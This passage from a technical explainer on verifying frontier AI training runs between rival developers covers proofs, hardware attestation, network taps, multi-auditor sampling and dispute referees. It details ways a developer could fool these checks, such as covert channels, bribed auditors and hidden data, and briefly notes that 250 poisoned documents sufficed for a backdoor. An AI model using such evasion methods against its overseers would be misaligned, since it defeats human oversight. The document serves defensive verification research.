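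Most of the gap exists because the newer design proves much less. For a table of 2,048 by 16,384 numbers, checking 4,605 entries instead of all 33.6 million cuts the work by a factor of about 7,300. Using circuits built for floating-point arithmetic, rather than imitating the chip in software, cuts it by another factor of 11, for a total reduction of about 80,000 times.

The remaining savings come from testing only a few steps. A proof that samples every layer of one step would cost about $14,000, and the budget covers ten of them, plus thousands of smaller proofs. Testing all 100,000 steps this way would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times as much as the training.

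Even $14,000 may be too low, because the calculation assumes 2,048 tokens per step. To check one entry in the update for a weight matrix, the virtual machine has to add up a product for every token. With 10 million tokens per step, the same method would need about 140 times as many constraints and cost nearly $2 million. The auditor could check only a sample of partial sums, but it might miss undeclared text in the others.

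### Thirteen open problems

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues compare their 36-month estimate with six to ten years for specialised verification chips. Meeting it depends on progress with 13 open problems:

| Area | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Proofs | 1. A faster check for rounded matrix multiplication<br>2. Fewer constraints per multiplication<br>3. A zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass |
| Repeatable training | 4. Repeatable attention calculations with less than 5% overhead<br>5. A precise description of how each type of chip rounds |
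| Independent observation | 6. An open network device that can keep up with the traffic<br>7. A reliable way to match that traffic to A's records<br>8. A way to observe chips within one machine<br>9. A test that separates hardware faults from cheating |
| Wider use | 10. Mixture-of-experts models<br>11. Reinforcement learning<br>12. Training across several data centres<br>13. Automatic conversion of training code into the required specification |

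They consider problems 3, 4 and 7 the most urgent and the backward pass the riskiest, because a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the system. They write that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the method used in the backward pass, for a model with at least a million parameters.

That statement is too broad. Elsewhere, the same paper describes zkDL (2023) as a proof of training for image models with tens of millions of parameters. It also says that VeriLoRA proves the backward pass for LoRA fine-tuning on a 13-billion-parameter model. Kaizen's 10-million-parameter model is another counterexample.

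In their formal description of problem 3, they claim only that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that chips use. This narrower claim fits the evidence better. zkDL and VeriLoRA both convert the numbers to a simpler form, and VeriLoRA trains only the small added matrices. These earlier results suggest that the backward pass can be proved in principle, but they don't show that the new design can reproduce a chip's rounding with an acceptable amount of computation.

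Solving problem 1 could cut the computation needed for the proofs by a factor of 10 to 100. With exact arithmetic, an auditor can test an entire matrix multiplication by multiplying both sides by the same random vector and comparing the results. Rounding makes the two sides differ slightly even when A is honest, so the auditor has to check individual entries. A test that tolerated small differences would have to prevent A from exploiting that tolerance to cheat.

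Hardware faults would make the verdict uncertain. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 undetected errors in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. If each fell in a different step, an audit of 1,000 steps out of 100,000 would include one to ten errors on average. An auditor who rejected every mismatch would probably reject an honest run, while one who allowed ten would let A hide a few false steps.

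The design also doesn't yet cover many of the models that rivals are arguing about. DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights. The proof would have to show that those weights were selected correctly, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues haven't worked out how to sample these selections or how much computation the proofs would take.

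## Testing secret records without a chip both sides trust

Until zero-knowledge proofs can cover a frontier run, an auditor has to test A's records in readable form. If the auditor does this on A's computers, B has no reason to believe the result, because A could program the machines to approve everything. If the auditor brings B's computer, A has to worry that the computer will copy the weights.

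Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". What A and B want is a secure evaluation environment, an isolated facility that takes in secret records and lets out only an agreed verdict. Three approaches would ask them to trust different things:

| Approach | Where the test happens | What both sides must trust |
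|---|---|---|
| Jointly controlled data centre | A neutral country | The building, its guards and the chips inside |
| Hardware attestation | A's own computers | The company that made the chip |
| Duplicated computation | An isolated room on A's site | Simple optical parts that both can inspect |

### Why inspecting the chips doesn't work

A leading AI chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. Harack, Trager and colleagues know of no way to image them all without destroying the chip (*Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025). Nobody knows how to prove that two chips are identical, so B could take apart dozens of A's chips and still learn nothing certain about the rest.

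Even a destructive inspection might miss some tampering. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a hidden flaw that researchers created by changing only a chip's dopants, the impurities that control how its parts conduct. The change added no circuits and left the layout alone, so an inspector would struggle to find it even with an electron microscope.

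Nuclear arms control faced the same problem. An inspector can examine a warhead with a radiation detector, but the readings may reveal how the weapon is built. Researchers developed information barriers, which analyse the readings inside a closed device and show the inspector only a pass or a fail. The inspector still has to worry that the host rigged the device to pass a dummy warhead, and the host has to worry that the device secretly stores the readings.

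Cankaya describes two attempts to build electronics that both sides could trust. CIVET ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect completely. TRIS used custom hardware to perform one operation on a compressed radiation spectrum. According to Cankaya, researchers failed over three decades to build mutually trusted electronics more complex than extremely minimal chips. A chip that simple would be far too slow to replay the training of a large language model.

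Even if the device is simple, whichever side tests it second could alter it during those tests. Harack and colleagues suggest a shared facility where engineers from both sides examine the hardware together.

### A data centre that both sides control

Harack and colleagues would put the test in a shared facility too, preferably in a neutral country. While A trains its model, its own data centre produces commitments to the data, code and weights. A later sends the encrypted records to the neutral site, and B sends its tests. The computers there check A's records against the commitments, run the tests, give both sides the verdict and delete the data.

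Nothing would enter or leave the building unless both sides agreed. Inspectors could confirm which machines were inside and how they were connected, and cameras and other sensors could monitor for later changes. Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the machines' memory if the host country tried to seize the machines.

But the inspectors still couldn't see inside the chips. The design relies on confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that hides data from whoever operates the machine, so it has the weaknesses of hardware attestation. The site would also be an obvious target for spies. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that its security problems have no publicly known robust solution. They say that no civilian AI data centre is thought able to withstand a serious attack by a capable state.

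Disconnecting the site from every network would make theft harder, but the monitoring equipment would have no obvious way to report tampering. For disputes that software can't settle, Harack and colleagues consider sending in human assessors, who in the most extreme version might have to live and work in isolation for years. They think construction could begin immediately, but acknowledge that such a facility may be infeasible.

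### A chip that signs a statement

Hardware attestation would let A keep its records at home. The chip's maker installs a private key in the hardware. When the machine starts, it hashes its own firmware and software, and the chip signs the hashes with the key. B checks the signature with the matching public key, then compares the hashes with those of the software it approved.

*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a prototype that used a Trusted Platform Module, a security component on the motherboards of most servers, to certify that particular code and data had produced particular weights. Anyone with access to the data could check it against the hash in the certificate. AICert worked only for fine-tuning. At the time, no third party had audited it and nobody had tested how well it resisted attack.

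Whether B can trust the signature depends largely on whether it can trust the chip's manufacturer. B has to believe that the manufacturer designed the chip to report accurately and kept no copy of the key. If A is American and uses Nvidia chips, and B is Chinese, B would be relying on an American company to resist the US government. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust any commercial vendor that much.

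B also has to believe that A can't extract the key, because A could use it to sign a false statement. Harack and colleagues point out that Nvidia doesn't design the confidential computing on its Hopper chips, such as the H100, to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. A owns the machines and could work on them for months. A's secrets may also be at risk. Harack and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that someone who measures a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can extract data despite confidential computing.

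*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that new on-chip monitoring would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years before enough data centres use it. Ansari argues that such hardware needs to make tampering evident, not impossible. This would deter a covert adversary, but only if B's inspectors can visit often enough to see the evidence.

### Three computers that must agree

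In Cankaya's proposal, each side relies on a computer it trusts instead of a shared chip. The parts that both sides must trust contain no digital logic. The most important is the optical splitter, which can be as simple as glass fibres fused together so that light from one fibre continues into two. Both sides can inspect it under a microscope. The proposal is nicknamed the Glass Perimeter after these fibres.

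The first half of the system records what goes in and out of A's machines:

1. A's AI chips sit inside a guarded perimeter. A network tap on each link across it copies the traffic and hashes it in groups of packets. The tap's logic is fixed, so nobody can reprogram it, and it doesn't interpret what it hashes.
2. Only the hashes leave the site. A and B both keep them.
3. A stores the traffic itself, or keeps what it needs to reproduce it, and writes a manifest that says which hashes belong to which files.

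The second half tests a sample, possibly much later:

4. B chooses some of the hashes and sends its choice through a one-way link to an evaluation environment inside A's data centre.
5. A supplies the traffic behind those hashes, along with the settings needed to repeat the computation.
6. Splitters send the same data to at least three computers, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party. Each computer rebuilds the files, checks them against the hashes and the manifest, and replays the computation.
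7. The computers compare their results. A verdict leaves only if they agree, and if nothing is wrong it may contain just the hashes that B chose.

If A can't produce traffic that matches a chosen hash, it fails the challenge. If the replay gives a different result, or the computers' results differ from each other, the two sides have to investigate.

The taps have a large advantage over a transcript for checking a training-data claim, because A writes the transcript itself. If A trains on undeclared text copied from B's model, that text has to reach A's chips. Once it crosses the perimeter, B holds its hash, and A must explain that traffic whenever B selects it.

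A could get around this by loading the text before the taps are switched on. To prevent that, B could have A's machines fill their memory with random data, then ask for randomly chosen parts of it back. A machine that answers correctly and quickly enough has no room left for anything else. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a pod (a group of chips that operate together) and hours for its drives.

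In the evaluation environment, a computer simple enough for B to trust completely is too slow to replay training. In Cankaya's design, this computer passes the calculation to a fast, untrusted AI chip without revealing the result that A claimed, so the chip can't simply return the expected answer. But A supplies the inputs, and if it has tampered with the chip, it could use a signal hidden in them to control what the chip returns. B should therefore choose its own fast chips and keep A away from them.

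### How A knows that nothing else gets out

B's devices have access to A's secrets at the taps and in the evaluation environment. In both places, a splitter gives A an exact copy of everything B's device sends. A hashes its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the tap sent those hashes and nothing more. The tap doesn't send timestamps, because their last few digits could carry hidden information. Instead, A and B record when each hash arrives.

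A malicious device could still send the right hashes while hiding a message in the exact timing or wavelength of the light. A therefore runs all outgoing signals through a gateway that converts the light into an electrical signal and then generates new light from it. The gateway can also release the signals in batches or at random times. Since B might suspect A of changing the hashes on the way, another splitter returns a copy of the gateway's output to B's device for comparison.

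B's challenges must travel over a link that can't carry anything back to B. The link has a laser only at B's end and a receiver only at the other end. An optical isolator blocks light from travelling back towards B, and A monitors the link for any light that gets through.

One leak remains, because B can see whether a verdict arrives. B could program its computer to agree with the other computers if A's dataset lacks a certain document, and to return a wrong result if the dataset contains it. The wrong result would prevent a verdict, so B would learn one bit of information from whether a verdict arrived. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key this way would take 256 tests, about half of which would end without a verdict.

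Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on the rate of such faults, with an investigation if B's computer exceeds it. The limit would have to be strict, because a single fault can carry more than one bit if B's computer can store a secret from one test to the next. The secret can then determine which test the computer spoils, which in a series of 1,000 tests is enough to convey about 10 bits. Wiping the computer's memory between tests would prevent this.

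A could also fake a fault by making its own computer disagree whenever a sample contains undeclared data. B would notice the missing verdict but might not be able to tell cheating from a hardware error. The third computer's result would help show which side was at fault. Cankaya leaves the rest of the investigation to negotiators, but without an agreed procedure, A could blame every failed test on a malfunction.

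### Why training is harder to monitor

Cankaya works through the design for inference, which means using a finished model to answer requests. A pod of a few hundred chips can do this with little outside communication, so the taps have a manageable amount of traffic to hash. During training, however, the chips constantly exchange weight updates, so either A would need a perimeter around the entire training cluster or B would need much faster taps inside it. Cankaya expects those taps could capture only random samples.

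Much of the traffic across the perimeter is unrelated to training data, such as maintenance sessions, file transfers and messages that coordinate the machines. Ideally, B would insist that A explain all of it, because A could hide text in any category of traffic that nobody checks. It is still unclear how much of a real data centre's traffic A could explain. Cankaya's cost estimate for the taps also depends on the answer, because it assumes that total traffic is at most about 100 times the traffic from users' requests.

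A might also avoid the taps by sending data through radio signals or the power lines. Filters, shielding and jammers can limit these hidden channels, but Cankaya considers keeping them below kilobits per second much more realistic than eliminating them. At 1,000 bits per second and four bytes per token, the 16 billion tokens assumed for the exchanges in Anthropic's complaint would take about 16 years to smuggle in. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor would take less than five hours. Compression would shorten both times.

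The three computers also need to get the same answer, although different chips round differently. Cankaya proposes that A record the chip type, software versions, batch size and how it divided the calculation among its chips, so that another machine can imitate the original rounding. Cankaya has demonstrated this for the language model Qwen3-4B, but only for inference and with an emulator that isn't yet optimised for speed.

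The replay could be expensive as well. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. If three parties each replayed 100 of A's segments, together they would need 120 H100 chips for a year, or 3% of the number used to train Shavit's trillion-parameter model, not counting the cost of taps or guards. The evaluation environment might be as small as three server racks. If each party had one rack of 72 H100s, the replay would take about 200 days even at full theoretical speed.

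### Guards and supply chains

All this depends on physical security, because A could run an extra cable around a tap or replace the tap with a copy. Cankaya proposes that the two sides continuously monitor the building's perimeter, the cabling, and everyone who enters and what they touch. Inspectors would also remove randomly chosen optical parts for laboratory tests. A would have to let possible spies work beside its most valuable machines, so Cankaya suggests inspection teams whose members have varied backgrounds and watch one another.

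The evaluation environment needs the tightest security because it holds A's weights and training data alongside computers controlled by B. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter there. A would prefer an environment at each of its sites so that no secret data has to travel, but each additional environment adds another place where information could leak.

Using three computers protects against a hidden flaw only if they don't all share it. Their parts and software should therefore come from separate suppliers, which may be difficult because few companies make advanced chips. An attacker could also practise on a replica in secret, then tamper with the equipment during manufacture or installation. Cankaya expects inspections and guards to be the main defence but doesn't yet specify how to secure manufacture and installation.

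### What exists so far

Some of the parts are already in commercial use. According to Cankaya, Deutsche Börse's Frankfurt exchange uses 60 devices to copy, timestamp and store its network traffic. Other parts still need to be built. Cankaya knows of no commercial tap that hashes traffic as the design requires. A treaty would probably also need a purpose-built device to remove hidden messages from network traffic, and the most advanced version so far runs on a reprogrammable switch.

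Two companies began building larger pilots in 2026. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, an article on the blog of Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, describes both. Amodo is combining network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Its recomputation method, DiFR, checks whether a model's answers match the declared model while tolerating small numerical differences. DiFR was designed for inference, so a successful pilot wouldn't show that the same equipment can verify training data.

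The startup Lucid Computing is running a testbed with racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team tries to defeat the verification methods. It has authority over the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. The design needs this kind of test because most of its security claims are still untested arguments. The article gives no detection rates, leakage measurements or costs for either pilot.

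## Several auditors, one set of records

A lone auditor needs the trust of both A and all its rivals. If the auditor works for B, A's other rivals may suspect it of making a private deal with A, and A may suspect it of spying. Suppose instead that three auditors test A's record. One works for B, one for another rival, C, and one for an institute in a neutral country.

With the extra auditors, the result no longer depends on one auditor's honesty. This protection requires that all three test the same record, that nobody can rig the choice of segments, and that no single flaw or bribe can compromise all three. The extra auditors add little to detection that one auditor couldn't achieve by replaying more segments.

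### Showing everyone the same record

Suppose A used text from B's model in 16 segments and text from C's model in another 16. A record that denied both would contain 32 false segments. A could instead give B's and C's auditors different records, each hiding only the text from that auditor's side, so that each record contains 16 false segments. If each auditor replays 100 random segments, the chance that at least one of them catches A falls from 47% to 27%.

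Deriving the starting weights from the dataset would block this trick, because A's real checkpoints can't fit two datasets. But this defence doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, so A could still try the trick there. If B's auditor has announced which segments it tested, and C's auditor plans to test the same ones later, A could also give C's auditor a new record whose false segments all lie elsewhere.

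The auditors can expose both tricks by comparing commitments. A signs the Merkle root of its record together with the run number, and sends it to every auditor before anyone chooses a segment. Two different roots signed by A for the same run would prove that A had given two accounts. The auditors could publish both roots without revealing any of A's data.

Comparison gets harder if the record grows over several months or new auditors join late. An append-only log helps, and Certificate Transparency, which protects web browsing, is the working precedent. A website proves its identity with a certificate from a company called a certificate authority. In 2011 intruders at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Google engineers then designed public logs where site owners can look for certificates they never requested. Chrome and Safari now reject new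 certificates without evidence that they were logged.

Each log is a Merkle tree that grows at one end, and its operator regularly signs the current root. Suppose a log with four entries has the root R4, and the operator adds four more entries whose combined hash is h5678:

```
R8 = H(R4, h5678)
```

The operator gives h5678 to an auditor who kept R4. The auditor can then recalculate R8 and confirm that the operator only added entries. If the operator had altered an old entry, it couldn't find a value that connects R4 to the new root.

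A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show them to different auditors. Both logs would pass this check, so the auditors also have to compare signed roots over a channel the operator doesn't control, which engineers call gossip. Browsers have made little use of gossip and rely more on requiring evidence from logs run by different operators. Gossip is easier for three auditors who know one another, since they could read the 32-byte roots to each other over the telephone.

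Verification systems for AI training have mostly assumed that every auditor sees the same records. Su and colleagues post commitments to a blockchain and assume that nobody can alter them there. Nguyen and colleagues rely on a tamper-evident ledger, but they test attacks only on the training record, not on the ledger. Any number of auditors can check the signed certificate that Liu and Sharma propose, but the auditors would still have to confirm that they all hold the same one.

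A shared ledger also makes it harder for A to shop for a lenient auditor. In Nguyen and colleagues' design, the ledger keeps every submitted run with its verdict, so a rejection stays visible when the developer tries again.

### A random draw that nobody controls

A joint draw of segments addresses two concerns about letting each auditor choose its own in secret. A might worry that B's auditor was picking the most valuable checkpoints, and C couldn't tell whether that auditor had warned A in advance.

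*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a training check with five auditors. Each auditor broadcasts a random number, and the numbers together form a seed that selects which segments (called "stages" in the paper) to replay. The scheme has a serious weakness, because an auditor who waits until the others have broadcast can choose its own number to suit A. If 1% of A's segments are false, a bribed auditor would need about three tries to find a number that selects 100 segments with no false ones. If 10% were false, it would need about 38,000 tries, which would still take an ordinary computer very little time.

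Commit-then-reveal randomness, a standard method in cryptography, prevents this:

1. After A has committed to its record, each auditor picks a secret random number and publishes a commitment to it.
2. Once all the commitments are public, the auditors reveal their numbers.
3. They combine the numbers into the seed.

One honest auditor is enough to make the choice of segments random. To choose one of 10,000 segments, for example, the auditors could add their numbers and keep the last four digits. Suppose two bribed auditors choose numbers that add up to 6,500. The honest auditor's number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9,999, so the total is still equally likely to select any segment. If A contributes a number too, it knows that the auditors didn't target particular secrets, even if all three are working against it.

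However, the last auditor to reveal knows the seed before anyone else. If that auditor has been bribed and the draw would expose A, it can claim a technical fault and refuse to reveal its number. If the others then leave that number out or start again, A gets a second draw. For a joint draw of 100 segments, this reduces the chance of catching a 1% falsification from 63% to 40%. Two bribed auditors who reveal last could choose among four seeds by each either revealing or refusing, which would reduce the chance to 16%.

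The auditors could each put down a deposit that they lose if they refuse to cooperate, but A could bribe an auditor and reimburse the lost deposit. They could also split each number into shares beforehand, so that any two auditors can reconstruct a number that the third withholds. This fails if two of the three refuse to cooperate.

Su and colleagues use a public random value, so no auditor can spoil the draw by refusing to take part. But everyone has to trust that nobody can influence the value. Mixing in the auditors' own numbers would protect against a rigged value only if those numbers stayed secret until the value appeared, and an auditor could then spoil the draw by refusing to reveal theirs.

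After a joint draw, the three auditors can still test different segments. Each can hash the seed together with its own name to get a separate list, and anyone can confirm that the auditor used the right list.

### What three auditors add

Suppose again that 1% of A's 10,000 segments are false and each auditor replays 100:

| Arrangement | Replays by honest auditors | Chance of catching A |
|---|---|---|
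| One honest auditor | 100 | 63% |
| Three honest auditors with separate lists | 300 | 95% |
| Three with separate lists, one bribed | 200 | 87% |
| Three with separate lists, two bribed | 100 | 63% |
| Three honest auditors with the same list | 100, each repeated three times | 63% |

One honest auditor that replayed 300 segments would also have a 95% chance of catching A, but if A bribed it, the chance would fall to zero. With three auditors, bribing one would lower the chance only to 87%. Both arrangements would probably miss a small falsification. If only the 16 segments that would hold the exchanges in Anthropic's complaint were false, 300 replays would catch A just 38% of the time.

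Testing the same list adds nothing to coverage, but it lets the auditors check one another. If two find a false segment and the third reports that it passed, the third is either dishonest or faulty. To combine the two approaches, each auditor could test 80 segments of its own and 20 that all three share. Together they would cover 260 segments and catch A 93% of the time. A bribed auditor would risk exposure only if the shared 20 included a false segment, which would happen in 18% of audits.

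These figures assume the auditors fail independently. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an auditor's replay software contains a flaw that lets A pass any false segment. If all three auditors use the same software, the chance of catching A falls from 95% to 86%, and adding auditors could not raise it above 90%. If each uses separately written software with its own 10% risk, the chance is 92%, and adding auditors would bring it closer to 100%.

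Shared hardware or funding has the same effect. If all three auditors replay segments on A's machines, A can deceive them all with one modification. If they all depend on fees from A, A can threaten all three at once. B should therefore count the separate things A would have to corrupt, not the auditors who sign the report.

Real independence is difficult to build and test. Cankaya's design needs three separately sourced computers. Cankaya also describes an earlier design, SAFER PATH, which combines many processors so that a hidden flaw in one can't control the result. SAFER PATH relies on the processors being physically different, but its prototype used 30 identical cores on one reprogrammable chip.

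### How many auditors must object

The auditors also need a rule for combining their verdicts. Requiring more auditors to reject a record before an accusation is made reduces false accusations but lets more cheats pass. To compare rules, B needs to know how often an auditor would reject an honest record.

When Su and colleagues reused their replay limits in other settings, the limits rejected 0.055% of honest segments on average. An auditor that replays 100 segments and rejects the record if any of them fails would therefore reject an honest record about 5% of the time. At the highest rejection rate they measured, 1.1%, it would reject an honest record 67% of the time.

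With three auditors, separate lists and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the results would be:

| Objections needed to fail A | False record passes | False record passes if A bribes one auditor | Honest record fails | Honest record fails if one auditor always objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 13% | 14% | 100% |
| Two (a majority) | 30% | 60% | 0.7% | 10% |
| Three (unanimity) | 75% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.25% |

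A majority vote performs badly here because the auditors tested different segments. If one auditor finds a false segment, the other two will usually have seen only genuine ones and will honestly vote to pass the record. A majority vote makes more sense when every auditor tests the same segments. Su and colleagues use it this way, but they assume that most of the committee is honest and exclude attacks that corrupt a majority.

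Zhao and colleagues require three of five auditors to agree on each stage. If no three agree, the protocol rejects the developer and all five auditors. Cankaya requires all three computers to agree, so any one of them can block a pass, but a disagreement leads to an investigation rather than automatic failure.

The auditors could do better by separating an objection from a conviction. Any auditor could object to a segment, and the others would then replay it. This would keep the 95% chance of finding a false segment and would clear A when the fault lay in one auditor's hardware. It wouldn't help if the limits were too strict for that segment, because every honest auditor would get the same false alarm. And if the auditors vote after the replay, two bribed auditors can still outvote an honest one.

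### Settling a dispute with a weak referee

Refereed delegation removes the need for the vote. Canetti and colleagues proposed it in 2013 for ordinary computer programs, and blockchain systems such as Arbitrum later adopted it to settle disputes over computations. If two parties start a calculation from the same state and end with different results, there must be a first step where their results differ. A referee can recompute that step to see who is wrong.

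Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, apply this to neural networks. In their setting, a customer gives the same training task to several companies and acts as referee if the results differ. The method would also suit a dispute in which A says that a segment ended at one set of weights and B's auditor says that it ended at another. It has two phases:

1. **Find the training step.** Both parties divide the disputed stretch into parts and send the referee a hash of the checkpoint at the end of each part. The referee finds the earliest hash on which they differ. The parties rerun only that part, divide it more finely and repeat the comparison until they reach a single step.
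2. **Find the operation.** A training step consists of many operations, such as multiplying two matrices. For each one, the parties list which operation it is, where its inputs come from, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee again looks for the earliest difference.

If the parties disagree about which operation comes next, the referee consults the agreed description of the model. If they disagree about an input, the party with the right one can prove it with a Merkle path to the checkpoint they both accept, or by pointing to the earlier operation that produced it. The referee has to run the operation only if the parties agree on it and its inputs but not on its output.

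With 100 hashes in each round, three rounds are enough to find one step among a million. The parties do more work than the referee. If they save N checkpoints at each level, the share of the disputed training that they have to repeat is:

```
1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)
```

This comes to about 5% for 20 checkpoints and 1% for 100. Storing the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters takes a few hundred gigabytes for 20 checkpoints and a few terabytes for 100.

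Arun and colleagues estimate that recomputing one operation takes a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. A and B can divide the largest operation in most language models into pieces that each need only dozens of megabytes of memory. They could continue dividing until they disagreed about one multiplication or addition. A very simple device could check a step that small, so in principle they could settle the dispute without a powerful chip that both sides trust.

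The referee accepts the honest result if at least one party is honest, but will accept a false one if they are all dishonest. It decides only whether A carried out the declared calculation correctly. Somebody has to replay the right segment and object before there is a dispute to settle.

The method also requires honest parties to get exactly the same numbers. With ordinary rounding differences, two honest parties would part at the first operation, and the referee would learn nothing from the mismatch. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library that performs additions in a fixed order on every chip. They measured how much longer this takes than ordinary software:

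| Task | Chip | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Training DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| Training Llama (1 billion parameters) | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Training Llama (1 billion parameters) | T4, 16 GB | 374% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of Llama (8 billion parameters) | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

Two companies that both trained the 1-billion-parameter model on A100s would use about 3.3 times the chip time of one ordinary run. Arun and colleagues compare this with cryptographic proofs, which they say take at least 10,000 times as much computing as the calculation itself.

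A's auditors would replay only samples, but A would have to use the reproducible arithmetic for its entire run. An extra 67% would be a very large overhead for a frontier model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues had far less overhead when they made training repeatable on a single machine, so A and its auditors would be better off using identical hardware if they can agree on it.

RepOps is also far from ready for a frontier run. It guarantees matching results only when each party uses a single chip, and it currently supports only 32-bit numbers, while frontier developers often train with 16-bit ones. Arun and colleagues implemented the dispute procedure but report benchmarks only for RepOps, which don't show how long a real dispute would take.

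If every auditor used RepOps, they would share any flaw in it. RepOps fixes the order of the additions, so separate teams could write their own versions and still expect identical results. That would restore some independence, though each version would need careful testing.

### Auditors who don't check

Even an auditor that takes no bribe can undermine the arithmetic by approving segments it never replayed. Zhao and colleagues call the underlying problem the Verifier's Dilemma. Once auditing deters developers from cheating, an auditor that cares only about its fee saves money by reporting success without checking. When all the auditors do this, cheating becomes safe again. Zhao and colleagues prove that no system of payments can make honesty the best strategy for both sides if checking costs something and auditors report only "success" or "fail".

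In simulations, an auditor paid for agreeing with the majority did best by checking nothing when every record was true. Even when a substantial share of the records were false, it did best by checking only 20 to 30 of its 50 stages.

B's own auditor has a reason to look for cheating whatever its fee, so the problem applies mainly to the neutral institute. Zhao and colleagues propose planting harmless "flags" for such an auditor to find. The flags are a secret selection of training stages, 20% in their experiments, that the developer runs with one of two alternative random seeds, so they use the right data in a different order. The auditor earns a reward for each flag it identifies correctly and pays a fine of twice that amount for each wrong report.

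The auditors commit to their reports before anyone reveals one, to stop a lazy auditor from copying the others. But the published pseudocode hashes only the list of verdicts. Honest auditors with the same stages should produce identical lists, and so identical hashes. A lazy auditor could therefore post another auditor's hash, then copy the list once it is revealed. Adding the auditor's name and a secret random string to each commitment would prevent this.

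The flags also give a cheat somewhere to hide. A developer can label a false stage as a flag. When the normal seed doesn't reproduce the stage, an auditor tries one of the two alternatives at random. If that fails too, it assumes that the developer used the other one and reports that flag without testing it. Honest auditors therefore give random answers about a false stage:

| Auditors working with the developer | Chance that five auditors catch a false stage they all check |
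|---|---|
| None | 1/2 |
| One | 5/16 |
| Two | 1/8 |

To make up for this, the auditors would have to check 1.6 times as many stages if one of them colluded and four times as many if two did. An auditor could do the extra work of testing both alternatives and discover that neither fits, but it would then pay the fine unless at least two others reported the same thing.

The incentives work only when auditors believe that cheating is rare. With 20% of stages flagged and a reward ten times the cost of replaying a stage, the formula in Zhao and colleagues' proof guarantees honest checking only if the chance that the developer cheats is below 3%. A's rivals would probably think the risk is higher, since they demanded an audit.

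If replays are exact, a simpler option is for A to give its auditors the starting checkpoint and the data for a segment but withhold the final weights and their hash. Each auditor would have to report the hash of the weights its own replay produced. An auditor that skipped the replay couldn't guess the hash, although A could still give it to an auditor it had bribed.

### What each extra auditor costs

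Zhao and colleagues tested their system on two small image models with a single graphics chip. For an honest run of 1,000 stages, an auditor that checked 50 of them used 6.1% of the original training time, so five auditors would together use about 30%. On the larger model, each auditor also received 658 MB of data, or 18% of everything the training produced.

For A, secrecy matters more than computing time. Three auditors with separate lists of 100 segments would together receive up to 600 checkpoints and, if A used each item once, 3% of the dataset. One checkpoint from near the end of training could be almost as valuable to a thief as the finished model. If each auditor had an independent 5% chance of leaking what it received, the chance of at least one leak would be 14%. Giving all three the same list would reduce the exposed data to 1%, but any of them could still leak it.

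A could reduce the risk by making all three auditors work inside one secure evaluation environment. But the auditors would then share a building, its guards and its power supply, and A might be able to deceive them all by compromising any of these. A transferable zero-knowledge proof would avoid the conflict, but nobody can yet produce one for a frontier training run.

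## What a verified record says about the data itself

If A passes the checks, its auditors can be fairly confident that specific bytes, in a specific order, produced its model. But B wants to know other things, such as whether A used B's text, taught its model to write cyber-exploits or copied B's model.

### One item, and the absence of one

A Merkle path and a replay of the right segment together prove that A used an exact document, but B should still read the training code before concluding that the model learned from it. Fine-tuning code often trains a model to predict the answers but not the prompts, so A could put promised safety text in the prompts, where the model would never learn to produce it.

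Proving that A didn't use a document requires the complete list of A's training data. B can help the auditors search that list by giving them the answers it sent to accounts it suspects. Liu and Sharma's rolling hashes would find any run of L tokens that those answers share with A's data. Even a checker with only the certificate and the finished weights could use the hashes to confirm that A didn't train on the questions in a public test.

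Suppose one of B's answers was "Close the outlet valve before you start the pump because high pressure can crack the housing". It has 16 words, and so 12 overlapping runs of five words:

| What A trained on | Hash of the whole sentence | Five-word runs that match |
|---|---|---|
| The exact sentence | Matches | 12 of 12 |
| The sentence with "exit" in place of "outlet" | No match | 9 of 12 |
| "If the outlet valve is open when the pump starts, the housing may crack under the pressure" | No match | None |
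| A French translation | No match | None |
| The sentence in Base64, a standard code of letters and digits (it begins "Q2xvc2UgdGhl") | No match | None |

All five versions give the same advice, but the search finds only the first two. Shorter runs would catch more rewritten text but also raise more false alarms, since many manuals contain the words "start the pump".

Rewriting takes little effort. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, write 15 or 16 paraphrases of each of 1,000 sentences, and a second model discarded any that strayed from the original meaning. If A treated B's answers this way, the auditors would have to compare meanings instead of bytes. They would also have to decide how similar two answers must be to suggest copying, because people who write about pumps independently often give the same advice.

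### How much of the data is of one kind

Now suppose A claims that less than 0.1% of its training text concerns cyber-exploits. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that A open randomly chosen entries of its committed dataset, inside a zero-knowledge proof if necessary, and run a public classifier on them. Hoeffding's inequality then limits how far the sample can mislead:

```
p ≤ p̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )
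```

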